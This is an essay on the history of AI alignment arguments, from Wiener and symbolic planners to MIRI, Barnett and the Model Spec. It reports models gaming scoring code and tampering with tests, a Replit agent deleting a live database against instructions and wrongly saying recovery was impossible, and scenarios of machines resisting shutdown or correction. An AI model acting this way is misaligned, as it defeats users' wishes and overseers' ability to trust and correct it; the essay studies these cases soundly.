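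Yudkowsky was a founder of what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. Critics of MIRI's scenarios said that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would also be clever enough to know what people meant. Rob Bensinger, also at MIRI, answered in 2013 that knowing what people meant would not make the machine act on it. In the main step of his essay, which Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) quotes, Bensinger argued that programmers don't fully understand human values when they write a machine's first goal, and that their imperfect version still directs the machine after it has learned to understand those values perfectly. They can't avoid this by telling it to adopt the right values later, because someone has to code that instruction too.

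A system cares about an outcome, in the sense used here, if it chooses actions because they lead to that outcome, whether or not it has feelings. The table-clearing planner already predicts that the push will break the dishes, but it doesn't care about the dishes, because its goal doesn't mention them. If somebody added a perfect model of its owner's wishes, it could also predict her anger, and it would still choose the push.

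### Loosemore's objection

Richard Loosemore, a scientist at Wells College in New York State, thought that such scenarios were self-contradictory. The title of his paper, *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014), refers to a machine told to maximise human happiness that puts everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical linked to pleasure.

Loosemore traced the scenarios to symbolic AI. In his view, they presupposed a "Canonical Logical AI", which stores its knowledge as propositions with clear meanings, states its goals in the same form and breaks them into subgoals, as planning programs had done since Newell and Simon's work in the early 1960s. He pointed out that nobody had built a generally intelligent machine of this type, whereas about seven billion people were working examples of another type. In that type, which he called swarm relaxation, many small units adjust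 to one another to satisfy many weak constraints at once. Motivation would work the same way, so a single badly written goal couldn't take over the system.

Loosemore's main argument was that the nanny has to believe its own reasoning is infallible. A machine that intelligent would know that its concepts are vague, that its probabilities contain errors and that it sometimes has to cut a search short. Its programmers tell it that the dopamine plan results from such an error. To go ahead anyway, it must treat its conclusion as beyond doubt, which contradicts what it knows about itself. He expected a machine in this position to notice the contradiction and redesign itself.

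A commenter in an online debate about the paper, *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, replied that the nanny needs no such certainty. It would listen to the protests, understand them and update its beliefs, but it would behave the same way because nobody had programmed it to want what its programmers want.

This reply is right about planners. The owner's protest is strong evidence that she wants her dishes whole, but it doesn't cast doubt on the prediction that pushing them off will clear the table. A planner programmed to treat its own reasoning as uncertain would recheck that prediction and confirm it.

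Loosemore's argument works better if the goal is an ordinary concept instead of a formula. Suppose the machine is supposed to promote human happiness but is uncertain what "happiness" covers. The protests are then evidence that lying on a drip doesn't count, so a machine that allows for its own errors should reconsider. They would have no effect on a machine that maximises a fixed measure of happiness, such as the number of smiling faces.

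He also discussed adding separate code to compare the machine's plans with its programmers' intentions. Yudkowsky had called this an extremely good idea, but warned that a machine told to maximise the programmers' satisfaction might do it by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asked why a machine that has to consult people before acting would rewire them first. Yudkowsky seems to have had in mind a machine that maximises approval, which it could increase by rewiring people. Loosemore seems to have meant one for which consulting people is a strict limit that ranks above the goal, like Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb constraints, so it can't rewire anyone without asking. With that design, someone has to specify which actions require consultation and what counts as an honest question.

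Language models resemble Loosemore's swarm more than his logical machine, because they contain no explicit goal sentence and their individual units have no clear meanings. If such systems avoid the nanny's behaviour by their nature, we would expect language models not to knowingly act against their users' wishes.

### Barnett's argument and MIRI's replies

Barnett reopened the dispute after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. He distinguished between specifying a function that tells good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as an ordinary person does, and making a machine pursue the outcomes that function rates as good. He argued that MIRI had treated both tasks as hard, and that GPT-4 came close to solving the first, since people could ask it whether an outcome was good and usually get a reasonable answer. He didn't claim that anyone had solved the second.

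One of Barnett's examples was a 2017 talk by Nate Soares of MIRI, which used Disney's version of the sorcerer's apprentice. The broom floods the room because its objective leaves out other things Mickey Mouse cares about, and Soares called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go. Barnett didn't expect near-future AI systems to fail so dramatically at filling a cauldron. A year later he restated his view, saying that many people who wrote about AI safety around 2015 had expected a machine to follow a flawed goal rigidly to its extreme, whereas language models usually do what the user meant.

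In the discussion under *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. The complexity of wishes mattered to him because it is hard to get anything into a machine's preferences reliably, and harder still to get something complicated into them. Soares had likewise described making the machine care as "the hard bit". He added that answering moral questions as well as a person does isn't enough, because a powerful machine needs goals that remain good when it pursues them with all its ability.

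Suppose a planner uses a language model to judge its plans, and the model wrongly approves one bad plan in a thousand. Someone who proposes a few plans will rarely see a mistake, but a planner that tries 100,000 bad plans will find about 100 that the model approves. If any of these scores higher than the good plans, the planner will choose it. EURISKO's search for high scores turned up H59 in much the same way.

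Bensinger asked for concrete ways that a good command of language would make alignment easier. One commenter suggested making AI systems reason in text, so that people can read their reasoning. Another participant doubted that human writing could teach a model values such as having a low impact on the world, since people don't hold those values. A commenter answered that people do write about these ideas, so a model could learn them.

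Both sides have a case about the history. In its 2017 technical agenda, which Barnett quotes, MIRI called it implausible that anyone could write out people's full intentions for a machine, even for simple tasks. It also warned that a system intelligent enough to work out those intentions might not act on them. So MIRI did consider specification hard, but well before GPT-4 it had also distinguished knowing what people intend from caring about it.

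MIRI was wrong about the timing. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised a remark that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Bensinger later acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected GPT-4's ability with language to come so early. Because it did, people can now use a machine's knowledge of their wishes while the machine is still weak enough to correct.

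MIRI's defenders argue that a model can be expected to learn facts before it learns good conduct. They reason that a false belief about cholera will make some of the model's predictions wrong, so training will correct it, whereas a bad preference needn't cause any wrong predictions. Critics answer that developers can penalise bad behaviour as easily as bad predictions, but that is true only of bad behaviour the developers' scoring can detect. If a model gets credit for passing programming tests, and passes by tampering with them, the training will make it tamper more often.

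### Easy questions and wrong answers

Models' knowledge also still fails, though not in the way MYCIN's did. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam. It grouped the questions into families of four close variants.

The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When the researchers required a model to be right across repeated tries and all the variants, the average fell to 85.8%. With several tries, these models got at least one right answer in every family of variants, so they could evidently answer correctly, but not reliably.

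These figures exaggerate how often models make mistakes in ordinary use, because each family began with a question that at least one of five models from early 2026 had got wrong. They also measure little of what Lenat meant by common sense, since only 16 of the questions concern common sense and physical reasoning, and another 8 concern cause and effect. Questions of visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with them than with text. Such errors still matter for a robot that clears tables, because it needs to see where the dishes are.

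Occasional errors matter more for an agent than for a program that gives advice. If each step of a task has a 97% chance of success and the errors are independent, a four-step task will succeed about 89% of the time and a twenty-step task about 54% of the time. MYCIN at least made the same mistake whenever the physician gave it the same answers, so its builders could reproduce the error and correct a rule. A model that miscounts the mugs once in thirty tries may pass every check its user runs.

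### Cheating by models that know better

METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, found another kind of failure. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025), it reported that models from several developers had obtained impossibly high scores on its tasks by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or subverting the set-up. This is specification gaming, commonly called "reward hacking" in systems trained on rewards.

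METR did not think the models had misunderstood their users. The models showed awareness that their actions weren't what the user intended, and they disavowed cheating strategies when asked about them. METR concluded that the models seemed "misaligned with the user's goals".

This is good evidence for Bensinger's distinction and against the strongest version of Loosemore's argument. The models were neural networks trained on human writing, without an explicit goal sentence, and they still acted against wishes they could describe. EURISKO was different, since nobody could have asked it whether Lenat would approve of H59.

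But the evidence doesn't support all of the genie story. Bensinger's genie pursues one fixed goal that its programmers wrote, whereas METR's models picked up a tendency in training that appeared only in some tasks. Barnett's claim that models *usually* do what people mean is compatible with this, since a model can be helpful in most conversations and still cheat when a task has a score it can manipulate.

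### Deleted files

Since Weld and Etzioni imagined their softbot, real agents have destroyed their users' data. Ars Technica reported two cases in July 2025.

In one of them, a product manager asked Google's Gemini CLI, an agent that issues commands on the user's computer, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if the folder existed, and its next commands overwrote the files one after another. STRIPS would have made the same mistake, because it too assumes that an action has the effects in its description. The agent had the right goal but the wrong information about the disk, and checking that the folder existed would have saved the files.

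In the other case, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from the company Replit. He had told it repeatedly not to change anything without his permission, but it deleted his live database. Afterwards it wrote that it had broken his instruction, and it wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data.

Lemkin's case is hard to diagnose. The agent had the instruction in its records, so it didn't lack information as MYCIN did. But deleting the database earned no obvious reward, so the case doesn't resemble METR's cases of models that cheated for a high score either. The agent may have failed to take the instruction into account when it acted, as Simon's architect may forget an earlier requirement. Its later admission doesn't establish the cause, because a language model can write a plausible confession from the record of what happened, whatever led to the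 deletion.

### A test for knowledge and motive

Asking a model whether it knew better is a start, but the question may suggest that something was wrong. A model that condemned every action it was asked about would appear to know better, even if it couldn't tell acceptable actions from wrong ones.

A better test would examine the model's judgement separately from its actions. Suppose a language model controls the table-clearing robot and scores higher when the camera sees fewer dishes. In one session, researchers ask the model whether the owner would be satisfied with a cloth thrown over the dishes. They mix in cases where covering the dishes is right, such as when painters are about to start on the ceiling. In another session, they give the model the task and the score and let it act.

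If the model can't tell the cases apart when it judges them, it lacks the relevant knowledge, and better training data or a clearer task description may help. If it judges them correctly but throws the cloth anyway, the researchers can try to find out why by reminding it at the start of the task that the owner wants the dishes put away. If the reminder stops the behaviour, the model had the knowledge and wasn't using it. If the behaviour continues, the score is probably influencing the model more than the owner's wishes are.

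The researchers could then reverse what the owner wants without changing the score, much as *LUDIUS* reversed its norms. A model guided by her wishes should throw the cloth over the dishes when she wants them covered and put them away when she doesn't, while a model guided by the score will throw it in both cases. The researchers should also vary how hard the job is to do honestly, because if a model cheats only when it can't do the job, giving it a way to report failure may help more than improving its values.

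Much of this would take little effort to run. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs* offers four short scenarios for doing so. Three adapt earlier experiments on chess, AI research tasks and whether a model resists being shut down, and the fourth is a more realistic version of the shutdown scenario. The scenarios are simpler and faster than the originals, which makes it practical to repeat them with small changes, though they may lose some realism. A model might also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in real use.

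By these standards, the miscounted mugs and the overwritten files are failures of knowledge or of its use, while METR's cases look mostly like failures of motive. METR's models answered correctly when asked, but only a test with a reminder or a reversed wish would show that they could use that knowledge while acting.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's approach now relies on what its models understand. On 29 October 2026 the company reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, avoiding harm, honesty, human agency and care. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explained that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The revised spec treats an instruction as usually the clearest sign of what a person wants, and it drops much of the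 old detailed guidance on style. OpenAI is also exploring ways to teach models why the principles matter.

MYCIN couldn't act on a reason, even when Clancey had written one down. But a language model can apply a reason to a case nobody foresaw, so the Spec can leave out most of the exceptions an expert system would have needed. The Spec still includes firm boundaries and human oversight, which don't depend on the model's judgment of each case.

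The Spec can describe what people want in more situations than a list of rules could. Whether a model acts on that description depends on its training, and a model that has learned to tamper with tests may still be able to explain correctly why the Spec forbids it.

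## Were the lessons carried forward?

OpenAI's Model Spec addresses a problem that Wiener described in 1960: a machine may do what people said instead of what they meant. But people at OpenAI may have recognised the problem independently. The clearest evidence of what alignment researchers took from earlier work is what they cited. Citations can mislead, since people don't credit everything they have read, but anyone can check them.

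### What two founding papers cited

Alignment research grew partly out of Yudkowsky's chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). In a draft, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that there were "no existing major works to cite" on the danger of AI causing a worldwide catastrophe.

The draft, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, lists 36 references. None is by Wiener or Lenat, and the list omits both McCarthy and Hayes's paper on the frame problem and Weld and Etzioni's paper. Two of the references are by founders of symbolic AI, the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop that gave the field its name and Minsky's book *The Society of Mind*. Yudkowsky cited both for what they left out. The proposal didn't mention safety even to dismiss it, and he recalled nothing in Minsky's book about making AI safe as part of building it. Minsky had warned about safety in 1984,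 but in the afterword to a science-fiction story, and the list doesn't include that afterword.

Yudkowsky searched for earlier work and found mostly short, non-technical papers whose only major shared reference was Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. Weld and Etzioni's paper also starts from Asimov, but it contains exact definitions and a planning method, so either he missed it or he left it out. His remark about major works is also hard to reconcile with Wiener's *God and Golem, Inc.*, which had won a National Book Award.

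One story from the symbolic period did reach Yudkowsky through programmers' folklore. He mentioned DWIM, short for "do what I mean", a feature that Warren Teitelman wrote to correct Lisp programmers' mistakes. He cited the Jargon File, a dictionary of hacker slang. In its account, Teitelman added DWIM to the command interpreter at a Xerox laboratory, and a colleague who wanted more disk space typed a command to delete his backup files. He didn't have any, so DWIM guessed that he meant all his files and began deleting them. He lost about half a dozen before he stopped it.

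*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper by researchers from Google, OpenAI and two universities, has a much longer reference list. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) describes it as a survey of 170 papers. Only two of the 170 are works of symbolic AI. Amodei and colleagues cited McCarthy and Hayes in the footnote that connects side effects with the frame problem, and Weld and Etzioni in a single sentence near the end, among other calls for research on safety. In discussing side effects, they credited an earlier informal treatment to Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford. They did not cite Wiener or Lenat. Most of the 14 works from before 1990 are about statistics or economics.

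Four of the five problems that Amodei and colleagues described have at least a rough counterpart in systems this history has covered.

| Problem in the 2016 paper | Earlier counterpart | Cited? |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful side effects | Weld and Etzioni's imagined softbot, which deletes files to free disk space | Yes, but only near the end |
| Gaming the score | EURISKO's H59, which took credit for other heuristics' discoveries | No |
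| Supervising a system when checking with people is costly | The Electric Elves, which weighed the risk of a mistake against the cost of a question | No |
| Doing damage while learning by trial and error | None that is close | – |
| Meeting conditions unlike those in training | MYCIN, which treated every case as part of its field | No |

The match is loosest for MYCIN, which had no training data and failed on cases its builders' rules didn't cover. But the gaps in the list are still surprising, because Amodei and colleagues remarked that there was less earlier work on wrong objectives than on the problems of learning. This was probably true of machine learning, which they were reviewing. Planning researchers had worked on objectives for years, using constraints, preferences and utilities, but they published in a different literature.

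### Three cases

Wiener received the clearest credit of anyone from the early period, though it came late. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, quoted Wiener's sentence about the purpose put into the machine in *Human Compatible* (2019), where he argued that researchers should stop building machines that pursue fixed objectives. By then, people had been discussing the worry for years without attributing it to Wiener. The LessWrong post comparing his article with Yudkowsky's writing presented the overlap as striking, which suggests that readers didn't already think of Wiener as the source. Both men wrote about genies, but they could have taken them from the same old stories.

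Russell also helped bring the warning to planning researchers. Klassen and colleagues open their 2022 paper on side effects with his example of a robot sent for coffee that kills everyone in its way. Their source is a Canadian radio item with a headline warning about AI that will "do exactly as it's told".

EURISKO is remembered largely because Yudkowsky admired it. *Let's reimplement EURISKO!*, a LessWrong post, quotes him as calling it perhaps "the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built". He was mainly interested in whether a program that improves itself can keep improving, a central question of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), his exchange with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky argued there that EURISKO had stalled because its improvements didn't lead to enough further ones. Hanson thought more highly of Cyc, Lenat's later project, and one of his chapters is called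 "I Heart Cyc".

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom included EURISKO's Traveller victories in a table of how well programs play games. So people remembered the program, but mainly for improving itself and for winning. LessWrong's wiki entry refers to its "legendary status" but also mentions the heuristic that put its own name on other heuristics' work. Krakovna's list of specification gaming examples later included that story, which fits better there.

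Lenat's remedy, a small part of the code that the heuristics couldn't change, had less chance of spreading. According to a post about reimplementing EURISKO, a programmer who had read one of his papers still wouldn't know what the main loop looked like. In 2025, METR found language models subverting the code that scored them. Lenat had faced the same problem, but the record contains no evidence that the models' developers had learned from his experience.

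Weld and Etzioni had the opposite difficulty. Their method was published for anyone to use, and the paper wasn't hard to find. It appeared in 1994 at the main American AI conference, run by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), and again in 2009 in a volume called *Safety and Security in Multiagent Systems*. Amodei and colleagues cited it in 2016.

In a 2022 paper at the same conference series, Klassen and colleagues wrote that incomplete objectives seemed to be "an overlooked topic" in classical planning, and that they were introducing the problem to the symbolic planning community. Their 33 references do not include Weld and Etzioni. Yet both papers rely on goal regression, which Klassen and colleagues traced to a 1975 report by Richard Waldinger. Planners had therefore kept using the technique, while the earlier attempt to apply it to side effects was forgotten.

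Klassen and colleagues said that research on agents that learn from rewards had inspired their work. The problem had thus returned to planning from machine learning, 28 years after Weld and Etzioni set it out for planners. Even if Klassen and colleagues had cited the 1994 paper, "overlooked" would still be a reasonable description, because one call to arms and a few related projects don't amount to a research field. Their own definitions, which measure harm by what other agents can no longer do, are also new.

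### Why so little was passed on

The change from handwritten models to learning explains part of the loss. Weld and Etzioni's test needs a list of each action's effects, and a neural network trained by trial and error doesn't come with one. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) similarly says that software safety engineering assumes people have explicitly programmed how the system is controlled. Amodei and colleagues praised the formal verification of an aircraft collision avoidance system, but added that such proofs are often not feasible for modern machine learning.

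That explains the loss of the methods better than the loss of the ideas. Distinguishing damage a robot can undo from damage it can't is useful however the robot works. Wiener's advice to keep a human critic doesn't depend on a handwritten model either. Planning researchers still write models by hand, so the change can't explain why they lost track of a planning paper.

Planning researchers may also have had little need for this work, because their handmade domains contained few things a plan could damage. Amodei and colleagues suggested that side effects and gamed scores had received "so little study in the past" because side effects are more likely in complex environments and an agent may need to be quite sophisticated to game its score dangerously. This explanation fits the softbots less well, since they issued commands on real computers, where many files could be lost.

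The collapse of the expert-systems market is a weaker explanation. In the late 1980s many companies found these systems expensive to maintain, and sales of computers built to run Lisp fell sharply. This may have made expert systems unfashionable to cite, and neither Yudkowsky's list nor Amodei and colleagues' includes anything about MYCIN. But the dates don't fit well. MYCIN's builders published their frank book about its faults in 1984, before the collapse, while Weld and Etzioni's paper, the Electric Elves and Fox and Das's book on safe medical systems all came after it.

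Alignment research began outside academic AI, which made earlier work easier to miss. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit that later became MIRI. His early book-length proposal, *Creating Friendly AI*, has an appendix on relevant literature with headings for background non-fiction, web pages about Friendly AI, fiction and video. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, begins its account with the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote about machines that design better machines in 1965, five years after Wiener's article appeared. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) argued that even a system with harmless goals needs careful design to keep it from doing harm. He presented it at the first conference on artificial general intelligence rather than at an established AI conference.

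Separate funding and venues also had some effect. The 2016 paper brought the two groups closer together. Researchers at leading laboratories and universities wrote it, and one of them had a grant from the Future of Life Institute, which funds work on large-scale risks. It also cited McCarthy and Hayes as well as Weld and Etzioni. But a shared venue did not guarantee that lessons would be passed on, as the two AAAI papers show, and the outsiders did more than most to keep EURISKO from being forgotten.

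### Science fiction, the AAAI panel and Etzioni's doubts

Many AI researchers also distrusted warnings that sounded like science fiction. Yudkowsky, relying on private conversations, thought the field had learned this caution from decades of grand promises followed by public embarrassment. Talk of human-level AI had become taboo, and anyone working to make such a system safe seemed to be claiming they could build one. Samuel's description of Wiener's fears as "almost paranoid" suggests that the attitude was older than most of those embarrassments.

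Eric Horvitz, the president of AAAI, commissioned a panel on long-term AI futures, which took up the subject in 2008 and 2009. Its members included Etzioni, Tambe, Wellman and Sheila McIlraith, later one of Klassen's co-authors, so several of them knew the planning work at first hand. The panel was generally sceptical about an intelligence explosion and about people losing control of AI on a large scale, but it favoured more research on understanding and verifying how complex systems behave, in order to reduce unexpected outcomes. This research was close to what Weld and Etzioni had asked for.

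Etzioni remained a sceptic. In 2016, when he headed the Allen Institute for AI, he asked AAAI's fellows when they expected superintelligence. Of the 80 who replied, 92.5% said it was more than 25 years away or would never arrive. He reported this in *MIT Technology Review* as evidence that experts didn't consider it a threat to humanity. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell answered in the same magazine that he had asked when it would come, not whether it would be dangerous.

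A year later Etzioni proposed replacing Asimov's laws with three rules, which Robohub's *Isaac Asimov's 3 laws of AI* (2017) reproduces. An AI system should be subject to all the laws that apply to its human operator, disclose that it isn't human, and not keep or reveal confidential information without explicit approval from its source. These rules are for regulators, whereas the 1994 constraints were instructions that a planner could check before it acted. They also cover different harms, since a softbot that deletes its owner's only copy of a thesis to free disk space could comply with all three.

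Etzioni's early and later views are consistent, since a softbot can delete the wrong file without being superintelligent. But his example counts against the idea that the lesson disappeared only because nobody who knew it was still around. Distrust of science fiction doesn't fully explain the disappearance either. Weld and Etzioni named their paper after one of Asimov's laws, and it still appeared at a leading conference. Amodei and colleagues avoided "extreme scenarios" involving superintelligence, and their paper carried the subject into mainstream machine learning.

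### Concerns with no clear symbolic precedent

The concern that a harmless-sounding goal can give a capable machine dangerous subgoals has at least a partial precedent in symbolic AI, although no planner of the period could have acted on such subgoals. Minsky speculated that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis might take over the Earth's resources to build more computers, and the 2010 edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook repeated the example.

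A precedent is harder to find for a system that learns a different goal from the one its developers trained it on. Suppose the table-clearing robot learns by trial and error, and its owner rewards it only when the dishes end up unbroken in the cupboard. In every practice kitchen, the cupboard is the only thing with a white door. The robot might learn to put dishes in cupboards, or to put them behind white doors. Both habits earn the same reward in these kitchens, so the reward doesn't favour either one. In a kitchen with a brown cupboard and an oven with a white door, a robot with the second habit would put the dishes in the oven.

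Yudkowsky's 2006 draft described a much larger version of this problem. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had proposed that machines should learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then value it. Yudkowsky asked whether a network trained on smiling faces would also respond to a tiny picture of a smiling face. While the machine was weak, it could produce smiles only by pleasing people, so it would seem to work. Once it became powerful, it might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiling faces, and it could resist correction.

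He compared this with a well-known story about an army neural network that was supposed to detect camouflaged tanks but had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones, because the photographs with tanks had all been taken in cloudy weather. He admitted that he couldn't find a first-hand source and that the story might not be true. Hibbard replied that the comparison didn't apply to reinforcement learning in general.

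A STRIPS planner can't have this fault, because the goal its author writes is the goal that directs the search, and somebody can read that goal if it is wrong. The nearest cases in earlier systems involved learning or evolution. Tambe's assistant Friday generalised too far from his answers and cancelled a meeting, and McCarthy and Hayes worried in 1969 about intelligent programs that people might evolve without understanding them. Wiener's advice to make sure of the purpose put into the machine doesn't help much with the robot and the oven, because the robot's owner did state the purpose correctly.
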